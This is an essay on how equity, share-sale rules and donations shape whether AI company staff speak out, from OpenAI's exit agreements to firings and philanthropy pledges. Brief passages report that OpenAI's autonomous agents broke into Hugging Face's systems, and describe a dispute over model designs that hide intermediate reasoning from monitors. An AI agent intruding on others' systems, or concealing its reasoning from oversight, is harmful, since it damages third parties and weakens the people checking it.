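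When the case came to trial in 2025, the company, now named Meta, called Acton as a witness. According to NDTV's *WhatsApp Had No Plans To Compete With Facebook*, he testified that WhatsApp had never planned to compete with Facebook as a social network, which supported Meta's defence. He was under oath, and his answer was consistent with his old dislike of extra features. But his testimony helped Meta resist what another wealthy critic had asked for. The judge ruled for Meta that November.

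Hinton drew a great deal of attention to the risks of AI a year before a series of resignations began at AI companies. He also backed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

Haugen probably had more immediate influence than any of the Facebook founders. In September 2021, while she was still anonymous, Facebook suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram after the Wall Street Journal published research from her documents. Unlike the founders, who could offer opinions and memories from years before, she had current evidence, which she could collect only because she decided to act while she still worked at Facebook.

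## AI company staff: what they own and who has spoken out

Haugen could copy Facebook's research because she still worked there. Thousands of people at AI companies now have the same kind of inside knowledge, and many of them are rich or soon will be.

### Who has been able to sell

OpenAI employees received more than $9 billion from at least eight share sales in five years, according to a count cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). Most of that came from one sale in October 2025, when more than 600 current and former employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, Mint reports. About 75 of them sold $30 million each, the most that OpenAI allowed.

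Those 75 people received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total. The others received an average of a little over $8 million each. Before tax, the biggest sellers each made as much as insider C's whole cushion, and the others averaged well above B's $5 million.

OpenAI made employees wait two years before they could sell their equity, so this sale was the first chance for many who had joined after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The company had also limited earlier sales to $10 million per person, which frustrated researchers who owned far more.

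An employee can still have a large stake after selling many shares. The October sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and by December 2026 the company was seeking investment at $1.25 trillion. Someone who sold $30 million of shares in that sale and kept another $30 million would have about $75 million in shares at the new price, ignoring dilution from new shares. Her shares would make up half of her wealth from OpenAI right after the sale, and more than 70% at the new price.

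Anthropic held its first buyback in May 2025 and, according to Wilson, another sale early in 2026. Its stock-market listing that November gave staff a much bigger opportunity to sell, but they have to do so in stages. KSL reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The table applies the rules Mint describes to a hypothetical employee with 100,000 vested shares, at the offer price of $83.

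| When | How much she may sell | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Listing day | 10% | $0.8 million |
| After the first quarterly results, early in 2027 | 35% | $2.9 million |
| Later, through a preset trading plan | 55% | $4.6 million |

An employee who sells shares under a preset plan must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. She can set up the plan only in a five-day window around the company's quarterly results, and many employees must then wait 60 days before the first sale. If the results come out in mid-February, those employees can't sell under that plan until mid-April.

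Under these plans, an employee who learns of a danger can't quickly sell her remaining shares before speaking out unless she has already scheduled the sale. Rose and colleagues argued that managers who can't sell have more reason to get a problem fixed, though their experiment supported this only where large rewards were available.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). If the hypothetical employee had sold 10% of her shares on the first day, her other 90,000 would have lost $2.1 million within days, without any whistleblower. That 21% fall is far larger than the average fall of 2.8% after a whistleblower's allegation. An employee who can tolerate such swings has little reason to keep quiet merely because her criticism might move the price.

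OpenAI's staff are still waiting for the company to go public. It filed to do so in June 2026 and planned to list that year, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in September Altman, the chief executive, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. Until then, staff depend largely on share sales arranged by the company, which decides when to hold them and how much each person can sell.

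### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. According to her description of the terms, quoted in Willison (2024), even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, and anyone who broke it or declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

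The agreement put vested shares themselves at risk, not only their price. If insider A's whole stake were vested, cancellation would lower her utility by 0.65, the same loss as if the shares had never vested, while a 20% fall in the price would lower it by only 0.10. Leaving the company would not end the threat, because the promise was for life.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly around the time it developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He refused to sign the exit agreement so that he would remain free to criticise the company, although the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him.

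Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. On the logarithmic scale, losing 85% of one's wealth is a loss of 1.90, compared with 0.12 for Brian Acton's sacrifice at Facebook. Counting Kokotajlo's future earnings would lower his figure, and he evidently had enough to live on, since he told people who offered to raise money for him that his family was doing fine. But most people with so much to lose would probably have signed, and the model fits his refusal only if he valued his freedom to speak very highly.

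After Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. The threat could still have worked even though OpenAI never cancelled any shares, because the company had no need to carry it out against people who signed.

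On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo could therefore expect to keep his equity, but he did not know this when he made his decision.

### Who spoke once the threat was gone

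Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade staff from criticizing the company over risks, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

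One signatory, William Saunders, had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He had resigned that February, and when someone later asked him why, he answered "no comment". His shift from silence to signing is what one would expect if the exit agreement had kept him quiet. He may also have found it easier to speak alongside others, or after Vox had made the issue public.

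Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of the former employees gave their names, but all four current employees signed anonymously. The letter came after OpenAI promised not to cancel vested shares, so the current staff were presumably worried about something else, such as their jobs, unvested shares or colleagues' reaction. Their anonymity fits the view that a financial stake discourages public objections, but staff with no shares might have been just as cautious.

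Far more employees left OpenAI than spoke out. Kokotajlo estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. If the exit agreements had been the main reason former employees stayed quiet, releasing them from those agreements might have led to more public criticism. Some may have had no serious complaint, and others may have wanted to stay on good terms with friends or future employers.

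In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots. Several of them also signed an open letter against its plan to convert into a more conventional for-profit company. Investors wanted that conversion, so any of the twelve who still owned shares were probably arguing against their own financial interests. Under the old exit agreement, they could have lost those shares for doing so.

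### Resignations in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained why in the New York Times, Scripps News reports. She worried that an advertising business built on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationship problems could give OpenAI a reason to manipulate them. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He also suggested that it was hard to make sure an organisation's values really guided its actions.

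The shareholdings of the two researchers, Hitzig and Sharma, are not public. Hitzig resigned four months after OpenAI's largest share sale, and Sharma resigned at about the time of Anthropic's sale early in 2026. This is roughly the timing one would expect if selling shares frees people to speak. But there is no public evidence that either sold shares, and OpenAI's advertising plans explain Hitzig's timing just as well.

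More is known about Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. They would have vested in November, the month the company listed. Ruth was in a similar position in month 11, when one more month would have secured her first shares.

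Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up his shares made his warning more believable, a benefit the earlier inequality leaves out. If a visible sacrifice makes people listen, owning a stake can make an objection more likely to succeed as well as more costly.

He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and has not said what they are worth. NDTV reports that the political scientist Robert Reich asked him at a Stanford event in November why he had kept them, and he replied, "I like money, bro". He agreed that it was "blood money" but said he would donate it only if he thought that would change anything.

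These shares may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic, but they also give him a stake in a company he accused of racing towards dangerous AI. Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, he could have lost the shares for making that accusation. The company's 2024 policy change may therefore have protected him more than his wealth did.

Reich suggested that owning OpenAI shares could damage Coxon's credibility. The shares could also plausibly add to it, because a shareholder who wants AI development to slow down is arguing for something that could make him poorer. But *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that sceptics suspect AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. If a warning raises the share price, a shareholder has a financial reason to give one.

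New information explains the timing of Coxon's resignation better than money does. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on how OpenAI's autonomous AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Coxon called the report a shock and resigned within days, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

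At Stanford he said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back to an AI company. More money would not have settled his doubts, which were about which choice would do more good. The officials in President Johnson's administration faced the same problem.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's post, the Associated Press reports. They did so two months before the listing, when staff had unusually large sums at stake. Perhaps they had already sold enough shares to feel secure, or trusted Anthropic not to punish them. Agreeing with a post that more than 100 million people had seen also exposed them less than writing it would have.

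### The researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. They had been arguing inside the company against new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, which researchers can check for signs of misbehaviour. The three worried that companies would adopt more powerful designs that wrote down less.

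Balesni wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to do this, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version without company secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt was also helping with the investigation.

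On 1 September, the news site The Information published design details of OpenAI's newest model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and suspected Greenblatt, according to Balesni. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to him. Greenblatt denies giving the site confidential information, and METR has since hired him.

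In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, but did not explain how.

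All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

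Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach or used one as an excuse. A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had angered the company by sending its board a memo about weak security.

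The three researchers' finances are not public. Balesni and Korbak joined OpenAI after leading a 2025 paper on monitoring AI reasoning, so neither had been there for two years when the company fired them. If the two-year rule still applied, neither could have sold any OpenAI shares. Both were outspoken before receiving any large sum from the company, and dismissal would have cost them their unvested shares.

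### What the law protects

The law protects fewer kinds of disclosure than Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing covers. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, says that Californian law protects employees who report to the government, law enforcement or inside their company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him and concludes that the three researchers probably wouldn't qualify for protection.

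Bullock wrote before the researchers had given their account, and he took no position on whether the dismissals were fair. If OpenAI fired them for the concerns they raised with managers and directors, those internal reports might qualify for legal protection. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also protects staff who work on catastrophic risks when they tell the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger.

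Someone who objects to a lawful decision, such as the choice of a less transparent design, may have nothing to report that whistleblower law covers. *A Right to Warn* argued in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated. An insider in that position has to rely on her own money, her colleagues' support and her employer's tolerance.

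The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. Suppose staff used to think they had a 10% chance of losing their stake if they spoke out, and now think the chance is 30%. Insiders C and D have the same savings, but D has six times as much to lose. D's expected loss rises from 0.07 to 0.20, while C's rises from about 0.01 to 0.04. If both value speaking out at 0.10, both would have spoken out before, but now only C would.

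A company can also reduce this fear by making clear what staff are allowed to share. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff nearly the same access to its offices and internal systems as an employee has. It told its own employees to share information with METR's staff, except in certain categories such as model designs. Employees who follow such a rule need less courage and less savings to speak, because they don't have to guess what will get them fired.

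### Letters with hundreds of signatures

The largest protest by AI company staff was in support of a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened, in a signed letter, to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The employees' stake therefore gave them a reason to revolt publicly against the board, although protecting the share price usually means keeping quiet.

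That doesn't show that most of them signed for the money. Many admired Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly, and some may have signed because everyone around them had. Signing also carried unusually little risk, because a company can't easily dismiss nine-tenths of its staff and Microsoft had offered to match their pay. Aschenbrenner says he was one of the few who refused to sign.

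In November 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's staff supported a public letter that might save their share sale. Seven months later, only four current employees signed *A Right to Warn*, which criticised companies like theirs, and all four did so anonymously. Besides differing in its likely effect on the share price, *A Right to Warn* made more contested claims and came from a small group that never sought hundreds of signatures.

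*Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had more than 1,100 signatures at launch. Hindustan Times reports that Wang and staff at other major AI developers signed a letter that summer, apparently this one, calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares, so the number of signatures suggests that people with a stake in a company sometimes speak out even when doing so might lower its value.

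But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so signing it probably carried little risk of punishment. An agreement that slowed every company would also hurt any one company's competitive position less than if it paused alone. Employees who signed might still hesitate to say that their own employer should stop training its next model.

### Which cases fit which prediction

The table sets these cases against the prediction that a cushion frees people to speak and the prediction that a stake keeps them quiet.

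| Case | Cushion | Stake | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Varied | Shares awaiting a sale | Neither: the stake encouraged protest |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | At most 15% of family wealth | Vested shares, at least 85% of family wealth | Neither: he refused to sign despite the cost |
| Saunders, 2024 | Not public | Probably vested shares | Silencing: he spoke after the threat ended |
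| Anonymous OpenAI signatories, 2024 | Not public | Probably unvested shares | Silencing, though they may have feared other losses |
| Twelve former OpenAI staff, 2025 | Not public | Any vested shares they had kept | Unclear |
| Hitzig and Sharma, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Unclear: the timing fits a freeing effect |
| Coxon, 2026 | Some OpenAI shares | Unvested Anthropic shares | Possibly freeing; counts against silencing |
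| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Varied | Varied | Neither |
| Balesni and Korbak, 2026 | Probably no proceeds from OpenAI shares | Unvested shares | Neither: outspoken despite the stake |

The exit agreements are the best evidence here that a stake can keep people quiet, because OpenAI explicitly required people to stay silent to keep their vested shares. The evidence that wealth frees people to speak is weaker. Coxon is the only critic in the table known to have kept valuable shares from elsewhere, and he hasn't said they helped him decide to leave.

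News coverage probably exaggerates how often AI staff speak out against their own financial interests, because giving up a fortune makes a better story. The full headline of Mills's article, for example, was about Coxon's lost equity. An employee who waited for her shares to vest, sold them and then published a careful criticism might attract much less attention, although her case would be better evidence that money frees people to speak.

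If researchers knew who the 600 or so sellers in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale were, they could check how many had criticised the company before and after it, and compare them with colleagues who had just missed the two-year requirement. But the sellers' names aren't public, and the comparison would need to account for longer-serving staff also knowing more.

Anthropic's selling schedule offers another test because the company set the rules before anyone knew what employees might object to in 2027. If unsold shares keep people quiet, public objections should become more common after the large release of shares that follows the annual results. There are probably too few individual critics to show this reliably. If one in a thousand of the 5,300 employees spoke out each year, there would be about five, and a rise to ten could easily be chance.

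Open letters could provide larger numbers. Researchers could invite the same staff to sign a critical letter, by name or anonymously, before the results and again in the summer, and see whether more of them gave their names the second time. They would also need to ask staff at a company whose shares were still hard to sell, for comparison, because another incident like the Hugging Face attack might make everyone more outspoken.

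## AI company staff who give their wealth to safety work and advocacy

Insiders who worry about their company's conduct can also keep their jobs and pay other people to act. An engineer with $10 million in shares could fund outside researchers who test her employer's models, or a campaign for stricter laws. Brian Acton similarly lent money to Signal, though he had already left Facebook. Giving doesn't fit neatly into Hirschman's scheme, because the donor stays and may not object to anything herself.

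### How staff give away shares

Staff often give shares through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that a sponsoring organisation manages. The donor gives up the shares permanently and can claim a tax deduction that year, but can wait to recommend which charities should get the money.

Mint reports that after OpenAI's October 2025 share sale, some of the sellers put their remaining shares into these funds. Suppose a seller sold the maximum of $30 million and gave away another $9 million in shares. US law generally lets people deduct donated shares worth up to 30% of their income for the year, so she could deduct the full $9 million. At a tax rate of one-third, that would save her $3 million. The gift would cost her about $6 million, and OpenAI's limit had already stopped her from selling the shares she donated.

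OpenAI also decides when staff can donate equity. It let current and former staff donate vested equity in 2021 and 2022, but did not do so again until November 2025, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Staff then had little time to decide how much to give.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic matches the shares its employees donate, giving three for each share from longer-serving staff and one for each share from newer staff. If a longer-serving employee gives 10,000 shares at the listing price of $83, her charities receive about $3.3 million, of which she contributed $830,000.

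About half of Anthropic's staff take part in this programme. Far fewer have publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income for life through Giving What We Can, a movement that began in Oxford in 2009. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic staff among its members. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, joined the movement as a student in 2010, long before he was rich.

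### Promised, set aside and spent

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made the largest promise. In the company's listing documents, each pledges 80% of their personal equity to philanthropy. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares. At the listing price, 80% of that is worth $112 billion, which matches the figure in most press reports. But the listing documents describe the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients.

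The table shows the value of the promised shares, in billions of dollars, at different share prices. The employee and matching figures are based on a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cites.

| Who promised the shares | Last private price, about $59 | Listing price, $83 | First trade, $111.50 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Co-founders | 79 | 112 | 151 | Revocable promise |
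| Employees | 14 | 20 | 27 | Pledged, but mostly not transferable before spring 2027 |
| Anthropic, to match employees | 33 | 46 | 62 | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Anthropic, through its Public Benefit Fund | 50 | 70 | 94 | Set aside, with no timetable for spending |

The last two rows show the company's money, not its staff's. Boston 25 News reports that the Public Benefit Fund is a company Anthropic owns and that, unlike a foundation, it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year or disclose as much. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

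Nobody has published a total for the shares that OpenAI staff gave away after the 2025 sale. Donor-advised funds also make gifts hard to trace, because the public can see what the sponsoring organisation paid out but not whose account the money came from.

Projections of future giving are larger and vaguer. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the value of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion, assuming both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Both estimates cover all causes, including global health and animal welfare, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

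Such figures can sound more certain as people repeat them. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money, describes more than $37 billion in donations that "could be in play next year". In an Associated Press story that KSL republished, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

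Much smaller sums have reached safety groups so far. Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient's biggest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook and later invested in Anthropic, so the grant is not a clear example of AI staff funding a critic.

### Political money in both directions

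Money in a donor-advised fund can't go to a candidate or a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Insiders who want to influence elections have to use other money, and disclosure rules make large gifts to super PACs easier to trace.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that his equity in the company was worth about $30 billion. In September 2025, he and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump, according to Lubin's *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs and relatives of criminals*. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* gives the same $25 million total. None of Brockman's earlier political gifts exceeded about $2,700. He said the couple wanted to support American innovation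 and constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector.

The Brockmans also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes stricter AI laws. The super PAC had announced that they would give $50 million, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second half never came. Their confirmed gifts to the two groups therefore total $50 million.

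Some OpenAI employees criticised the gift to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June 2026, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction Leading the Future had caused and had no plans to give more. The next month, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance later claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind.

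Brockman's message suggests that his colleagues' objections mattered, although he had also disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending. The employees' money can't have caused his decision, because they announced it afterwards. It was also less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given the other side. If insiders argue through donations, the richest have by far the most influence, and their financial interests may differ from those of their worried colleagues.

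Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has recently begun giving to Republican causes, according to *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026). That alone doesn't show which AI laws he favours. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Anthropic said that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also justified its later gift by citing the need for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which could hold back foreign competitors as well as serve national security. Anthropic presented those controls as a way to protect the lead of the United States and its allies. Because this was company money, it is weak evidence of what employees would fund with their own.

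### Does giving make an insider freer to speak?

An insider who gives shares away has less to lose if the price falls. Insider D has $30 million in savings and $30 million in shares. If all the shares have vested and her disclosure lowers the price by 20%, her utility falls by 0.10. If she has already given away 80% of the shares, it falls by only 0.03. If her company could cancel vested shares, as OpenAI's old exit agreement allowed, cancellation would lower her utility by 0.66 without the gift and by 0.17 with it. A revocable pledge would not have this effect, because she would still own the shares.

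The founders can give away wealth without giving up power. Sataua reports that the seven together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each can keep a say in how those votes are cast after giving away 98% of their shares. They can also change the company's conduct without protesting, so the choice between giving and objecting matters more to ordinary employees.

Planning to donate her shares can also give an employee a strong reason to keep quiet, even if she wants none of the money for herself. Suppose insider C plans to donate 80% of her $5 million in unvested shares once they vest, and her employer will add three shares for each one she gives. Her charities would receive $16 million. If objecting carries a 50% chance of dismissal, it costs the charities $8 million on average. If she sees only a 5% chance that her objection will succeed, success would have to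 do as much good as a $160 million donation to justify the risk.

People who take well-paid jobs to donate more, known as "earning to give", may find this reasoning especially persuasive. It could be correct if the objection is minor and the charity is very effective. An employee who thinks her company might cause a catastrophe would reach a different conclusion.

Giving might also replace dissent by easing a donor's conscience. Someone who has paid for a safety laboratory may feel that she has done her part, which would lower *m*, the moral relief she expects from speaking out. Psychologists call this moral licensing. It is plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence of it among AI company staff.

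The few known cases show that people can give away their wealth and also speak out. Takvim lists Jacob Coxon among those who took the 10% pledge, and he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The OpenAI employees who backed the Guardrails Alliance did so with a donation that opposed their own president's politics. But one public critic among 50 or more pledgers is too few to tell whether pledgers speak out more than their colleagues. Even if they did, their values might explain both the giving and the dissent.

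### Can the recipients criticise their donors' employers?

Donations can pay for people who are free to say what an employee can't. Outside researchers have no shares to forfeit, and their findings can prompt insiders to act. Coxon resigned after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. But outsiders often need the company's permission to see important information. OpenAI invited Redwood to investigate, whereas Frances Haugen, as a Facebook employee, could copy the company's research without asking. So a donor who stays silent may be funding people who know much less about the danger than she does.

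The recipients may also depend on the company indirectly. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires these reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do these reviews. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still worry that a harsh report would upset its donors.

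Transformer also quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and will favour charities that suit their interests. If so, the harshest critics would never get a grant, and no recipient would need to soften its criticism. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, says this has already happened. She accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests.

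Coefficient has close ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But a funder could also turn PauseAI US down because it thinks the group's strategy is mistaken or ineffective, and Elmore's accusation doesn't show which reason applied. Transformer is a small counterexample, since it published the accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder.

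Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have tried to reduce the conflict of interest. KSL reports that, according to a spokesperson, they moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. But if the non-profit has kept the shares, the money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's value.

Coefficient told Transformer that it increasingly works with donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger has said there is plenty of room for other funders and that he doesn't expect Coefficient to dominate. More funders would make it safer for a charity to offend any one of them. That protection would be weaker if most of the new donors worked at the same company and owned the same shares.

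People are already competing for the money. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* describes a chat group in which someone asked for suggestions to pass on to Anthropic employees. Members immediately promoted their own projects, including many that didn't fit the request. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that charities may become less honest to raise funds, which would damage a community where recipients have been unusually frank with funders. Both posts are early warnings from people close to the charities, and neither shows that a group has withheld criticism of Anthropic.

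Researchers could look for signs that money from Anthropic staff influences safety groups by comparing what the groups publish about Anthropic and OpenAI before and after they receive it. If the groups became gentler towards Anthropic but not towards OpenAI, that would suggest the money had an effect. But donors would have to let the groups name them, or researchers wouldn't know which groups to compare.

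### Safety budgets that depend on share prices

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. The pledges at Anthropic support this. The shares in the table rose in value from $176 billion at the last private funding round to $334 billion at the first public trade. By 23 November they had fallen to about $263 billion, though no one had changed their pledge.

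A safety group that hired staff based on the highest figure might have to lay them off after a crash. It might also hesitate to publish findings that could lower the price of the shares that fund it. Current budgets depend less on Anthropic than the projections do, because much of Coefficient's money came from Facebook. That could change quickly if Anthropic's employees become the main donors.

Effective altruists already went through one such collapse when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised large grants, and some charities later had to return money they had received. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, told Transformer that donations from Anthropic staff would not face the same demands for repayment, because the staff earned their shares legitimately. Unpaid pledges could still lose most of their value.

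Donors can reduce the risk by giving early and letting the charity or fund sell the shares as soon as the rules allow. A group that holds five years' costs in government bonds can criticise Anthropic without endangering its budget. But many donors expect the shares to keep rising, and Transformer reports that buyers have struggled to find Anthropic employees willing to sell. An employee who waits for a higher price may eventually give more, but until then she keeps her stake in the company and the safety group doesn't have her donation to spend.
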